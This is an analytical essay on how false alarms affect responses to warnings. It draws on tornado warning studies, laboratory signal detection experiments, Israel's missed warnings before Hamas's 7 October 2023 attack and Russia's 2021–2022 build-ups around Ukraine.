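In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false. After allowing for the strength of each tornado, how early the warning came and other factors, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in this false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

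The false-alarm ratio here is the share of warnings that prove false, not F, which is the share of harmless occasions that set off a warning. In the table above, the soldier's F was 16% at first, but 90% of his reports were false. Calculating a forecaster's F would require counting the storms for which he rightly issued no warning, and it isn't obvious which storms to include.

Simmons and Sutter's result comes from deaths and injuries, so it is hard to attribute to people telling interviewers what the interviewers want to hear. But the data don't show what anyone did after hearing a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to interpret, or more houses with poor shelter, and a statistical model can only adjust for measured differences.

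### Two surveys that disagree

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues phoned households in 17 American counties between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning. In 804 interviews, they asked people what they had done, then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over the previous three years.

People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. In the statistical model, each additional percentage point in the false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 2%, so ten points lowered them by about 18%. Every ten points also lowered the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by almost 40%.

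But these people did not seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's ratings in the main model, and their ratings did not predict whether they had acted.

This is odd if people ignore warnings because they have concluded that warnings are unreliable. They may instead have habituated without noticing. A quiet season should partly undo that, but Trainor and colleagues interviewed each household only once, so they couldn't test this. Respondents may also have meant something else by "false alarm". About 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that didn't develop as predicted, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and 7% were thinking of siren tests and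 malfunctions. A resident who thinks a false alarm means a broken siren could truthfully say that there are hardly any.

A third possibility is that the link between false alarms and inaction is partly an accident of which counties were sampled. Everyone in a county shares one false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values, yet the statistical tests appear to treat the interviews as independent. The events also varied widely, from a violent tornado in Kansas to a weak one in the Bronx that came without a warning. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

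Lim and colleagues surveyed about five times as many people, 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states, in the summer of 2016. They asked whether people had acted on a past warning and used postcodes to look up the false-alarm ratio in each person's county over five years. Neither the ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. People again thought their warnings were much more accurate than they were. On average, they estimated that 39% were false, but the average across their counties was nearly 90%.

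The southeastern survey can still put an upper limit on the size of any effect, even though false-alarm ratios in the region are almost uniformly high and, for about 30% of participants, every warning in their county had been false. Its margins of error imply that each percentage-point rise in the false-alarm ratio lowers the odds of acting by at most about 0.7%, if at all, compared with the 2% that Trainor and colleagues estimated. The two results therefore conflict. The southeastern survey has more people and far more counties, but it relies on people remembering what they did months or years earlier, while Trainor and colleagues asked within weeks.

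Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have taken action, while a survey of students in Nebraska found the opposite. Lim and colleagues call their finding counterintuitive and don't explain it, but taking action may itself make people think false alarms are more common. People who go to the basement at every siren learn how often nothing happens, while those who ignore sirens may not notice whether a tornado touched down three miles away.

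On a different question, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. Participants also reported more relief and gratitude than anger after a false alarm. But these are predictions about themselves, and Trainor and colleagues' interviews suggest that people aren't good at seeing how false alarms affect them.

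Neither survey can show whether false alarms change people's criterion or their sensitivity. Trainor and colleagues mostly interviewed people who had just had a real tornado nearby, so they mostly measured hits. Researchers would also need to know what the same households do when a warning is false. If those households have also stopped taking shelter on those days, they are demanding more evidence.

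### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested false alarms in an experiment, which avoids the problem that counties differ in many ways. Each student played the manager of a company that salts roads in winter. Each virtual night, the student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000.

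A miss therefore cost $4,000 more than salting would have, or four times as much as a false alarm, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computerised aid advised some students to salt when the chance reached 20%, and others when it reached 10%, 30% or 40%.

Even the best advice looked bad night by night, because 64% of the recommendations at the 20% mark were false alarms. In an earlier version of the game, students stopped following the aid after an average of only three nights.

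Students made the worst decisions when the aid recommended salt at the 10% mark, where 68% of its recommendations were false. They trusted it more as false alarms became rarer, but their decisions didn't always improve. At the 40% mark, where 53% of recommendations were false, the aid missed many freezes, and students followed it no more closely than at the 10% mark. Raising the mark from 20% to 30% didn't significantly affect their decisions or compliance. Showing students the probability of a freeze alongside the advice improved both their decisions and their compliance.

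The four groups saw false-alarm ratios between 53% and 68%, a narrow range compared with the differences between real counties, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if forecasters halved the number of false alarms. The benefit of showing probabilities is easier to apply. A student who read that there was a 25% chance of a freeze, salted the roads and then woke up to a mild morning had not seen the forecaster make a mistake. Probabilities also let people with different costs choose their own thresholds for acting, which a plain recommendation to act doesn't allow.

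### When forecasters raise their threshold

The people who issue warnings have a criterion too. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". Lim and colleagues also note that since 2012 forecasters have warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and a smaller share of their warnings have been false. With skill unchanged, a fall in both is the pattern expected from a criterion shift. Forecasters made this shift deliberately, under pressure to reduce false alarms, not because they had grown used to tornadoes.

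Whether this was a good idea depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is. Simmons told the Monitor that there is merit in reducing false alarms, because tornadoes are more likely to kill people where false alarms are common. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure, because they found no clear sign that false alarms make the public complacent. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that neither approach would change casualties much, since false alarms and short notice affect casualties by about the same amount, and forecasters can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. Better radar could reduce both by raising d′.

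### When threats become rare

Military analysts and airport screeners spend most of their time looking at things that turn out to be harmless. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

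Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in 2007 with more experiments, some of which used X-ray images of luggage. When targets were rare, false alarms fell along with hits, so the volunteers' criterion had shifted, not their sensitivity. Most of the researchers' attempts to make volunteers adopt a better criterion failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and volunteers got immediate feedback.

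Stephen Mitroff and Mathias Fleck argued that many of the misses happened because people got into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the wrong key. When Mitroff and Fleck let people correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that with harder images, such as luggage, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

By the formula above, the volunteers were right to demand more evidence. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm and one image in a hundred contains a target, the best observer would demand a likelihood ratio of 99. But for an airport screener, missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless bag. The habit volunteers learn in the laboratory would therefore be reasonable only when a miss has minor consequences.

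David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect in 2018. They showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some people, the researchers cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these people started calling purplish dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither telling them in advance that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this.

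The same thing happened with threats. When threatening faces became rare, people began to rate neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would have accepted earlier. In signal detection terms, they lowered their criterion, while Wolfe's volunteers raised theirs.

A 2021 study by researchers from both groups suggests an explanation. When people learned after each dot whether they had been right, they became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue as blue dots grew rare. Without feedback, they became more willing. People who get feedback learn how rare blue dots are, so they adjust as they should under the formula. People who get no feedback can only compare each dot with the others they have seen, and a purplish-blue dot looks blue among purple ones.

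A soldier who watches drills gets feedback each time no attack follows. Like Wolfe's volunteers, he should therefore become harder to convince that an attack is coming. An official who rates how hostile each incident is may never learn whether his ratings were right. If incidents become rarer, he will probably start to count milder ones as hostile.

The opposite effect matters more for a growing threat. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common in one experiment, people became stricter about what counted as blue. If officials do the same with hostile incidents, they may stop counting the mild ones as all incidents increase, and their reports will understate the rise. The evidence for this comes only from dots. A written definition of an incident should prevent most of the undercounting.

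### Alerts that prevent an attack

Signal detection theory assumes that someone eventually learns whether the signal was real. Michael Handel pointed out that military warnings often don't allow this. If an army goes on alert, the enemy may see that it has lost surprise and call off its attack. The alert was correct and it worked, but people will remember it as a false alarm.

Suppose every report by the soldier in the table leads to an alert, and every alert makes the enemy cancel. The soldier prevents 17 of the 20 attacks the enemy plans. His record will show three attacks, all of which he missed, and 174 false alarms, so his captain would have good reason to replace him. If the captain also uses the record to estimate how often drills turn into attacks, his estimate will be far too low, and he will demand more evidence than he should. Tornado forecasters don't have this problem, because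 a siren has no effect on the tornado.

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack, and it raised its army's readiness at considerable expense. No attack came. It is unclear whether the alert played any part in that, and Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, later said that he had postponed the war for political reasons. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had thought war unlikely all along. His standing rose because he seemed to have been right, and he still thought war unlikely in early October, when Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing again.

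## Hamas's visible training before 7 October 2023

Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that although Israel spent decades studying how it was surprised in October 1973, groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology all returned before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, sent several thousand fighters into Israel, where they killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. They had rehearsed much of the attack in the open, but the evidence only partly supports the explanation that people had become used to the threat.

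### Four exercises called Strong Pillar

Between December 2020 and September 2023, Hamas held four joint exercises, all named Strong Pillar, with Gaza's other armed groups and posted polished videos of each on social media. BBC News' *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October* reconstructs the exercises from this footage. The Los Angeles Times' *Hamas practiced in plain sight*, an Associated Press report from the week of the attack, adds detail on the last two.

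| Date | What Hamas showed or said |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2020 | Fighters overran a mock tank with an Israeli flag, dragged away a crew member and raided buildings |
| 26 December 2021 | A commander said the drill would tell the enemy that walls on Gaza's border would not protect them |
| 28 December 2022 | Fighters stormed a mock military base and took hostage men playing Israeli soldiers |
| 12 September 2023 | Fighters blew up a copy of the border gate, drove through in pickup trucks and cleared a mock Israeli town |

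Hamas held the fourth exercise nearly four months earlier in the year than the others, but the date had an innocent explanation because it fell around the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza. The sign at the mock town's gate had the name of an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. Bradley Bowman, a former US Army officer, told the Associated Press that Hamas seemed to want Israel to expect raids there instead.

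The BBC located 14 training sites in nine parts of Gaza. One was 800 metres from the border barrier and within 1.6 km of an Israeli observation tower. It lay several metres below ground level, so patrols may not have seen into it, but they would almost certainly have seen the smoke from explosions there. Israel knew about some of the sites, because in April 2023 it bombed the one that Hamas had used for the first exercise. Amir Avivi, a former deputy commander of the Israeli division on the Gaza border, told the BBC that the military knew about the drills but "didn't see what they were training for".

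Hamas did keep some things hidden. The BBC found no footage from before the attack of the motorcycles that crossed the broken fence. Hamas had filmed its paraglider training by August 2022 but published the footage only once the attack had begun. Milshtein, a retired colonel who once headed the military intelligence department for the Palestinian territories, had known about the videos and was still surprised. He told the Associated Press that Israel knew about the drones, the booby traps and the naval force, and that "the surprise was the coordination between all those systems".

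### The plan that Israel already had

Israeli intelligence also had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall. Hanauer and Connell describe a 40-page document in which drones knock out the cameras and communications along the border before fighters attack military bases and villages. The plan called for attacking on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, and 7 October was both.

Accounts differ on when Israel obtained the plan. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that intelligence officers found a rough version in 2018, which came to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention, and a detailed one in May 2022. The Jerusalem Post dates the detailed version to March 2022. *Bringing Politics Back In*, an essay by the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, gives April 2022. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) puts it almost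 a year before the attack.

According to Hanauer and Connell, the heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, received a briefing on the plan in May 2022. In July, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force stationed on the border, told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat their troops faced in defending Israel. Senior officials thought Hamas could not carry it out, and took no action.

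Ynetnews reports that the army did little about the plan after that. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, Southern Command summed up a conference in a document of about 60 pages, one of which mentioned a large assault above ground. The document called this a "raid", not an "invasion". Southern Command's worst-case scenario for a surprise attack was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. On 7 October, several thousand attackers crossed at more than a hundred points.

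Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in January 2023, has said nobody told him about the plan until after the war started.

### The people who raised the alarm

Young women conscripts, known in Hebrew as *tatzpitaniyot*, did much of the watching, on screens showing footage from the border cameras. During the summer of 2023, they reported Hamas fighters training to destroy border posts and attacking mock-ups of tanks. One lookout later described drones flying once or twice a day, some within 300 metres of the fence, and an exact copy of an Israeli observation post at a Hamas camp. According to Jones and Pinfold, a junior non-commissioned officer named Noa Melman wrote three reports on unusual training close to the barrier. Career officers in military intelligence replied, in effect, that Hamas was keeping up its fighters' skills and morale.

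The most persistent warnings came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, whom the Israeli press calls V. She had followed certain Hamas units' drills and overheard their members talking about killing everyone in particular Israeli villages. In late September or early October 2023, she wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered one of her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." (Stein attributes V.'s message to a border lookout, but Hanauer and Connell seem to be right to credit V., since The Jerusalem Post also describes her warning her superior that September.)

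The Post's reporting helps explain the reply. V. had been warning of an invasion since 2022 but had never come close to giving a date. She had done the research on her own initiative, and her unit mainly collected intelligence rather than interpreting it. After the exchange in September, she and the lieutenant colonel agreed to keep discussing the matter. He either did not pass her warning up the chain of command or did so only on 3 October, in vague terms.

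Other officers, in Southern Command, expected a smaller attack. Around the Day of Atonement, 24–25 September 2023, some thought Hamas was so likely to raid a few outposts and take hostages that they recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but Southern Command raised its readiness, and the army sent more infantry to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. No attack came. One officer said afterwards that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, had seen the preparations and "decided to wait". According to Stein, confidence in deterrence grew, and the army moved forces away from the border again.

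At about the same time, special teams that the army had set up to challenge its assumptions about Hamas reported their findings. They largely agreed that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want an escalation. Their next report was due in November.

### The night of 6 October

In February 2025 the IDF published its investigations into the attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises the one covering the night before. Military intelligence and Southern Command received five signs that evening and night, including dozens of newly activated SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened in the preceding weeks, months and years without leading to an attack.

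Stein gives more detail, though some of her figures differ. At about 11 p.m., an intelligence officer received indications that a well-known Hamas commander was preparing a cross-border raid, and officials in the Gaza Division concluded that it was routine training. Hamas also activated mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards, hundreds by her account. Senior officers considered this a "weak signal" because Hamas had done it before without attacking. They discussed the situation by phone at midnight and again at about 3 a.m.

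They also had reasons for inaction that had nothing to do with precedent:

- The previous week, details had leaked from an Israeli cabinet meeting that suggested Israel was considering killing senior Hamas leaders, so Hamas had a reason to be nervous.
- Commanders did not want to reveal to Hamas how they were watching it, and a visible alert might have done so.
- One of Unit 8200's technical systems broke down at 11 p.m. and did not work again until 5 a.m. Its commander said that he had reported the fault, but the report did not reach the senior leaders, who could have mistaken the lack of further signals for good news.
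- Most of those involved had only part of the picture.

The border was also unusually calm. Hamas had organised riots at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but on Friday 6 October there were none. A duty intelligence officer told investigators that he had nothing to write in his daily report. Some commanders brought their children to the base for the holiday.

Halevi and the head of Southern Command decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. But according to Stein, senior officials thought Hamas might be planning a kidnapping, so they sent a team to the border that was trained to deal with limited incursions. They also alerted two other teams. Hamas attacked at about half past six.

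### False alarms that may have been real

During the war, Israel learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading before. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the IDF's investigations, lists April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Ynetnews reports at least two occasions, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. Nobody in Israeli intelligence had recognised this at the time.

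| When | What Hamas was doing, as Israel learned later | What Israel did | What officers concluded when nothing happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Close to invading | No known alert | Nothing |
| October 2022 | Close to invading, according to the Post | No known alert | Nothing |
| April 2023 | Close to invading | Warned of possible danger | The warning was a false alarm and a waste of resources |
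| Late September 2023 | Not known | Reinforced the border | Hamas was afraid to attack |

If these reports are right, Israeli officers were learning from a misleading record. Suppose an officer counts ten tense periods, none of which led to an attack. Laplace's rule from the tornado section puts the chance that the next one will lead to an attack at 1 in 12. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, he should sound the alarm when the evidence is at least 1.1 times as likely before an attack as at other times. If he then learns that Hamas had been about to attack in three of the ten periods and counts those as attacks, the chance rises to 4 in 12, and he should sound the alarm even when the evidence is only 0.2 times as likely before an attack as at other times. Without that information, he would demand evidence more than five times as strong as he should.

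The ten periods are invented, and it is debatable whether an attack that Hamas called off should count as an attack. The record also contains fewer mistaken "false alarms" than it first appears to, because the IDF seems to have issued a warning in only one of the three cases, April 2023. In the other two it missed the danger completely, and because no attack came, nobody learned of the mistake.

V.'s colleagues judged her by the same record, and thought her overdramatic partly because she had been predicting an invasion since 2022 and none had come. Her early warnings look much better given what the army knows now.

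The reports do not explain why Hamas held back each time. If the April 2023 warning led Israel to take visible precautions, those precautions may have deterred Hamas, which is the problem Michael Handel described with military warnings. The officers who believed that Sinwar had decided to wait in September came close to seeing this problem. But they treated his waiting as evidence that he was deterred, when it was equally good evidence that he still meant to attack once the extra troops had gone.

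These claims come from the army itself. According to the Post, intelligence officials brought up the three near-attacks to show that the main failure was one of imagination, shared by all of Israel's security and political leadership. That explanation is convenient for the officials, but they had little reason to invent three near-attacks that they had failed to detect.

### A belief about Hamas

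The most common explanation for the disaster is what Israelis call the conception, in this case the belief that Hamas was content to govern Gaza, was deterred from a major war and could not have fought one anyway. Hanauer and Connell cite senior figures who expressed it over several years. In December 2021 the head of military intelligence spoke of Hamas's "growing commitment to governing". In June 2023 Netanyahu told party leaders he was convinced Hamas was deterred. Ten days before the attack, he, his defence minister and the heads of the army and the security service agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation.

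Israeli officials saw fresh confirmation of the conception when Hamas stayed out of Israel's fights with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. They also thought that Israel had badly hurt Hamas in the May 2021 war. The IDF believed it had destroyed 100 km of Hamas's tunnels, and it thought the whole network was much smaller than it was. The Jerusalem Post reports that the true figure was 25 km out of 500.

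The conception that Hamas was deterred is hard to separate from a raised criterion, because both that belief and repeated harmless drills increase the amount of evidence an officer demands. An officer who dismisses a warning might do so because of what he thinks Hamas wants, because the last five warnings came to nothing, or both.

Senior officers dismissed Jericho Wall as unrealistic soon after they read it in 2022, before V.'s warnings could have become tiresome and before the false alarm of April 2023. So at least some of their disbelief came from their view of Hamas and not from being tired of warnings. But they had already seen two of the Strong Pillar exercises, so the timing doesn't entirely rule out recalibration.

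### Politics, weak signals and an unlikely plan

Hanauer and Connell also blame the government's priorities. The army and intelligence agencies moved resources from Gaza to other threats, including Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank. Stein puts more weight on politics. She argues that the far-right parties that joined Netanyahu's government in December 2022 cared most about settling the West Bank, so a quiet Hamas suited them and they had no reason to question the assessment that it would stay quiet. In the summer of 2023, the heads of two intelligence agencies warned that Israel's enemies saw its internal turmoil as weakness and might go to war, but Netanyahu discounted the warnings.

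Stein argues that the military's misjudgment fitted so well with politicians' views that nobody challenged it, but does not claim that politicians caused it. Jones and Pinfold go further and argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions set by the Prime Minister's Office. The evidence for deference is mostly indirect, since military and political leaders said much the same things. However, one senior officer said that officers were afraid to speak up to their superiors, and even to politicians, who wanted only calm in Gaza.

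Political priorities explain well why so few people were looking. According to Stein, the department responsible for warning of an invasion had only three junior staff left. Those priorities explain less well what happened to the reports that did exist. A lieutenant colonel who read a detailed account of Hamas rehearsing an invasion and judged it imaginary had some other reason, even if the mood among senior leaders made it easier for him to say so.

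Avner Barnea, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, mainly blames cognitive biases and a failure to interpret weak signals correctly. This fits the last night fairly well, since a few activated SIM cards and some movement among rocket crews are ambiguous. But the strength of a signal depends on its history. Another batch of SIM cards means little if Hamas often activated them and never attacked, but it should have caused alarm if Hamas had also activated them on the nights in 2022 and 2023 when it nearly attacked. In that case, the officers on the phone could not have known that the earlier activations were a reason for alarm.

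Israel also picked up weaker signals than it could have because, for years, Unit 8200 had concentrated on Hamas's senior leaders and did not track its lower-ranking commanders. One captured fighter told interrogators that he had phoned his commander during the preparations to say he was going back for a rocket launcher he had forgotten. The IDF's investigators described the army as "deaf and blind" the night before the attack.

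Yet a lack of intelligence can't be the whole explanation. The next chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, appointed an expert committee to review the army's investigations. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports the committee's conclusion that various units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence". Both descriptions can be true, because Israel knew in great detail what Hamas was planning but not when it would happen. This is the gap between broad and precise warning that Erik Dahl describes.

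James Wirtz, an American scholar of surprise attacks, explains the failure with Handel's "risk paradox". The riskier an operation looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. Some evidence for this comes from Hamas itself. Raad Saad, the commander who turned the idea into a detailed plan, lost his post because he opposed carrying it out. He expected Israel's response to destroy Gaza and bring down Hamas. Israeli officers who doubted that Hamas would attack had, in a sense, reached the same view as Saad. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller about undercover agents, had also rejected a script in which Hamas stormed the fence as implausible.

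The paradox does not depend on a shifting baseline, because an officer who had never seen a Hamas drill could still read the Jericho Wall plan and decide that nobody would be so reckless.

### Drills as deception

Deception can work by changing what an enemy considers normal, so it is not always a rival explanation to recalibration, though it is often listed as one. According to Stein, from early 2023 Hamas fighters openly and repeatedly approached the fence to desensitise the people watching them. The Friday riots also gave cover for placing explosives along the barrier. Hamas's leaders seem to have staged phone conversations that they knew Israel would intercept, and they told most of their fighters about the attack only hours beforehand. Ali Barakeh, a Hamas official in Beirut, told the Associated Press that some fighters had thought they were going to another drill.

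It is less clear that the Strong Pillar exercises were part of this effort. A commander trying to lull Israel would not usually announce that its walls won't protect it. The exercises also had other purposes, including training fighters and showing that Gaza's factions were united under Hamas. The joint headquarters that ran them dates from 2018, and the first exercise took place nine months before the September 2021 conference at which Hamas-backed planners discussed how to run the country after defeating Israel. Hamas may have begun the exercises for those other purposes and discovered later that Israel paid them little attention.

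The Post similarly doubts that Hamas stayed out of other groups' fights purely as a trick. Hamas had also stayed out in 2019, but then undermined the impression of restraint by going to war in May 2021, which would be odd if its restraint had always been part of one long deception.

### Did anyone get used to the drills?

The lookouts on the Gaza border saw the most drills, and they were among the most alarmed. If repetition had simply dulled people's responses, the lookouts should have become the least worried. V., who had studied the drills for more than a year, also grew more worried. This is closer to sensitization than to habituation, but it is probably neither, since both the women and the officers were reasoning about what they saw.

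Much of the lookouts' testimony dates from after the attack, and lookouts who had grown bored had little reason to give interviews about it. But Melman's reports and V.'s messages date from before the attack, as does a document that the Gaza Division distributed on 19 September 2023, which describes Hamas units practising raids on mock Israeli outposts and the handling of hostages. These records also show that slow change blindness explains little here, because the observers saw the change and wrote it down.

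The lookouts' superiors, by contrast, mostly saw reports about drills, along with reports about Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank. They might have habituated to the reports, like the students who clicked through the same security warning for three weeks. Differences in rank and, as Jones and Pinfold cautiously suggest, sexism may also explain why senior officers discounted what the lookouts told them.

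The quiet Friday is a rough test of whether the officers had habituated, because even a weaker stimulus can revive a habituated response, as the soft tone did in the experiment on twins. After a summer of weekly riots, an empty fence was a striking change, and the officers noticed it and were reassured. Their attention had not faded much, but they had come to assume that riots meant trouble and quiet meant peace.

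The investigators' account of the final night looks most like a raised criterion. Officers noticed each sign, considered it and dismissed it because earlier ones had come to nothing. The best evidence for this is the contrast with late September, when Southern Command reinforced the border because it feared a limited raid. Less than two weeks later, with SIM cards going live and a known commander apparently preparing to cross the border, the army feared something similar but left the troops' readiness unchanged. In between, the army had sounded an alarm and nothing had happened.

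That comes close to the same observer judging the same thing differently at two dates, but the later decision also involved a holiday, a calm border, a broken computer system and a wish to protect sources. The army's senior officers had hardly believed in an invasion to begin with, so the army need not have become harder to convince of one. The false alarms probably affected its readiness for a raid. That could still have mattered a great deal, since the investigators thought that a higher state of readiness might at least have disrupted the attack.

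The officers may also have become worse at telling a drill from an attack. By October 2023 Hamas's preparations for a drill and for an invasion looked so alike that some of its fighters could not tell which one they were in. One invasion and a handful of known alerts are too few to distinguish this loss of sensitivity from a higher criterion for raising the alarm.

A lowered baseline played a smaller part. Ynetnews reports that some senior officers who read Jericho Wall in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan in 2018, so they took it for a new and ambitious document rather than one Hamas had been developing for five years. People familiar with the evidence say that commanders might otherwise have asked for more troops. The IDF's investigators drew the same lesson and recommended keeping experienced staff in intelligence posts for longer. Like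 Pauly's young fisheries scientists, the officers did not know what had come before them, although the army had the earlier record in its files.

### What the inquiries have left open

Sami Turgeman, a retired general, led one of several reviews that followed the IDF's investigations of February 2025. His review examined the quality of those investigations and identified warning signs that the army had not fully followed up. In the year before the attack, for instance, Hamas reorganised its artillery to fire heavy barrages at observation systems near the border and improved its means of breaching the barrier.

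Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining how the army handled Jericho Wall. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he blamed the intelligence failure on the army's reliance on technology. His panel had still not published its findings in early October, as Oren Solomon, a reserve general who had worked on the earlier investigations, complained in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* (2026). Solomon suspects the delay is political. Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when Israel first found the plan, was by then running against Netanyahu, and Zamir had commanded Southern Command.

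Zamir closed the army's own investigations on 4 October 2026. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that at the same event he gave V. a certificate of appreciation and praised her "intellectual courage".

For the question of whether officers got used to the threat, the most useful evidence is still missing from the public record:

- A list of the earlier nights on which Hamas activated SIM cards or moved rocket units would show how good the precedents were, especially if it could be matched with the dates of the near-attacks.
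- Hamas's reasons for holding back in 2022 and 2023 would show whether any of Israel's alerts had worked.
- Written estimates by the same officers at different dates, with the likelihood of an attack stated as a number, would show whether their judgments moved after the alarms of April and September 2023.
- Records of what ministers knew would help to separate political pressure from honest error, because the army's investigators did not examine the political leadership.

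The last of these may be the easiest to obtain. Netanyahu has long refused to set up a state commission of inquiry, which could summon witnesses and would be independent of the government. On 25 November 2026, a month after he lost his majority in an election, parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create one. The commission would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and publish an interim report within a year (Karmel, 2026, *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*). The bill has to pass three more readings (Benson, 2026, *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*).

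## Russia's two troop build-ups around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

The evidence on Hamas's drills concerns one country's officers, so we can't tell from it how another army would have judged them. Russia's build-ups around Ukraine allow a comparison, because several governments watched much the same forces gather twice. The first, in spring 2021, ended without a war. The second began that autumn and ended with the invasion of 24 February 2022.

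The United States, Britain and Estonia warned of a large attack, while the governments of Ukraine, France and Germany mostly doubted that one would come. If the first build-up made people respond less to the second, the governments most exposed to the first should have been the slowest to believe that the second would lead to an attack.

### The spring of 2021

In March and April 2021 Russia moved tanks, artillery and air defence systems towards Ukraine and into Crimea, which it had annexed in 2014. *Russia's Coercive Diplomacy* (Lee, 2021) mentions scores of videos of the movements on TikTok, Telegram and other sites. On 31 March the US military's European Command raised its alert level to "potential imminent crisis" because of estimates that more than 100,000 Russian troops were in position, according to *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border*, an analysis by the Washington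 think tank CSIS. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that Ukrainian sources put the number at up to 80,000.

On 22 April Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the troops had completed a snap inspection and would return to their bases by 1 May. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, welcomed this, saying that a reduction of troops on the border "proportionally reduces tension" (The Moscow Times, 2021). But analysts at OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, estimated that 90% of the force stayed near Ukraine because its permanent bases were there. They estimated that Russian and separatist forces facing Ukraine numbered about 150,000 after the "withdrawal", which they considered a media exercise.

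It is unclear whether the spring build-up was a bluff. *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph (Jones, 2026), reports that Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, later said it had not been for "diplomatic effect" and that Vladimir Putin was clearly considering some kind of military action. In June President Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva, partly to offer Russia a way to step back, and the White House came away believing that it had defused the crisis. If Haines was right, anyone who concluded from the spring that Russia only makes threats was misled, as Israeli officers were by Hamas's near-attacks.

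### The second build-up in numbers

Russia began moving troops towards Ukraine again in October 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Buildup Along the Ukrainian Border* (2022) describes that spring's build-up as "similar but less expansive". One public estimate for early November was 90,000 troops, reported in OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

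| When | Estimated Russian troops near Ukraine | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2021 | More than 100,000 | CSIS |
| Early November 2021 | 90,000 | OPB |
| December 2021 | 70,000, with up to 175,000 possible | US officials, in Gustafson and colleagues |
| Late January 2022 | More than 100,000 | General Mark Milley, in the Congressional Research Service briefing |
| February 2022 | More than 150,000 | Estonia's foreign intelligence service, in Gustafson and colleagues |

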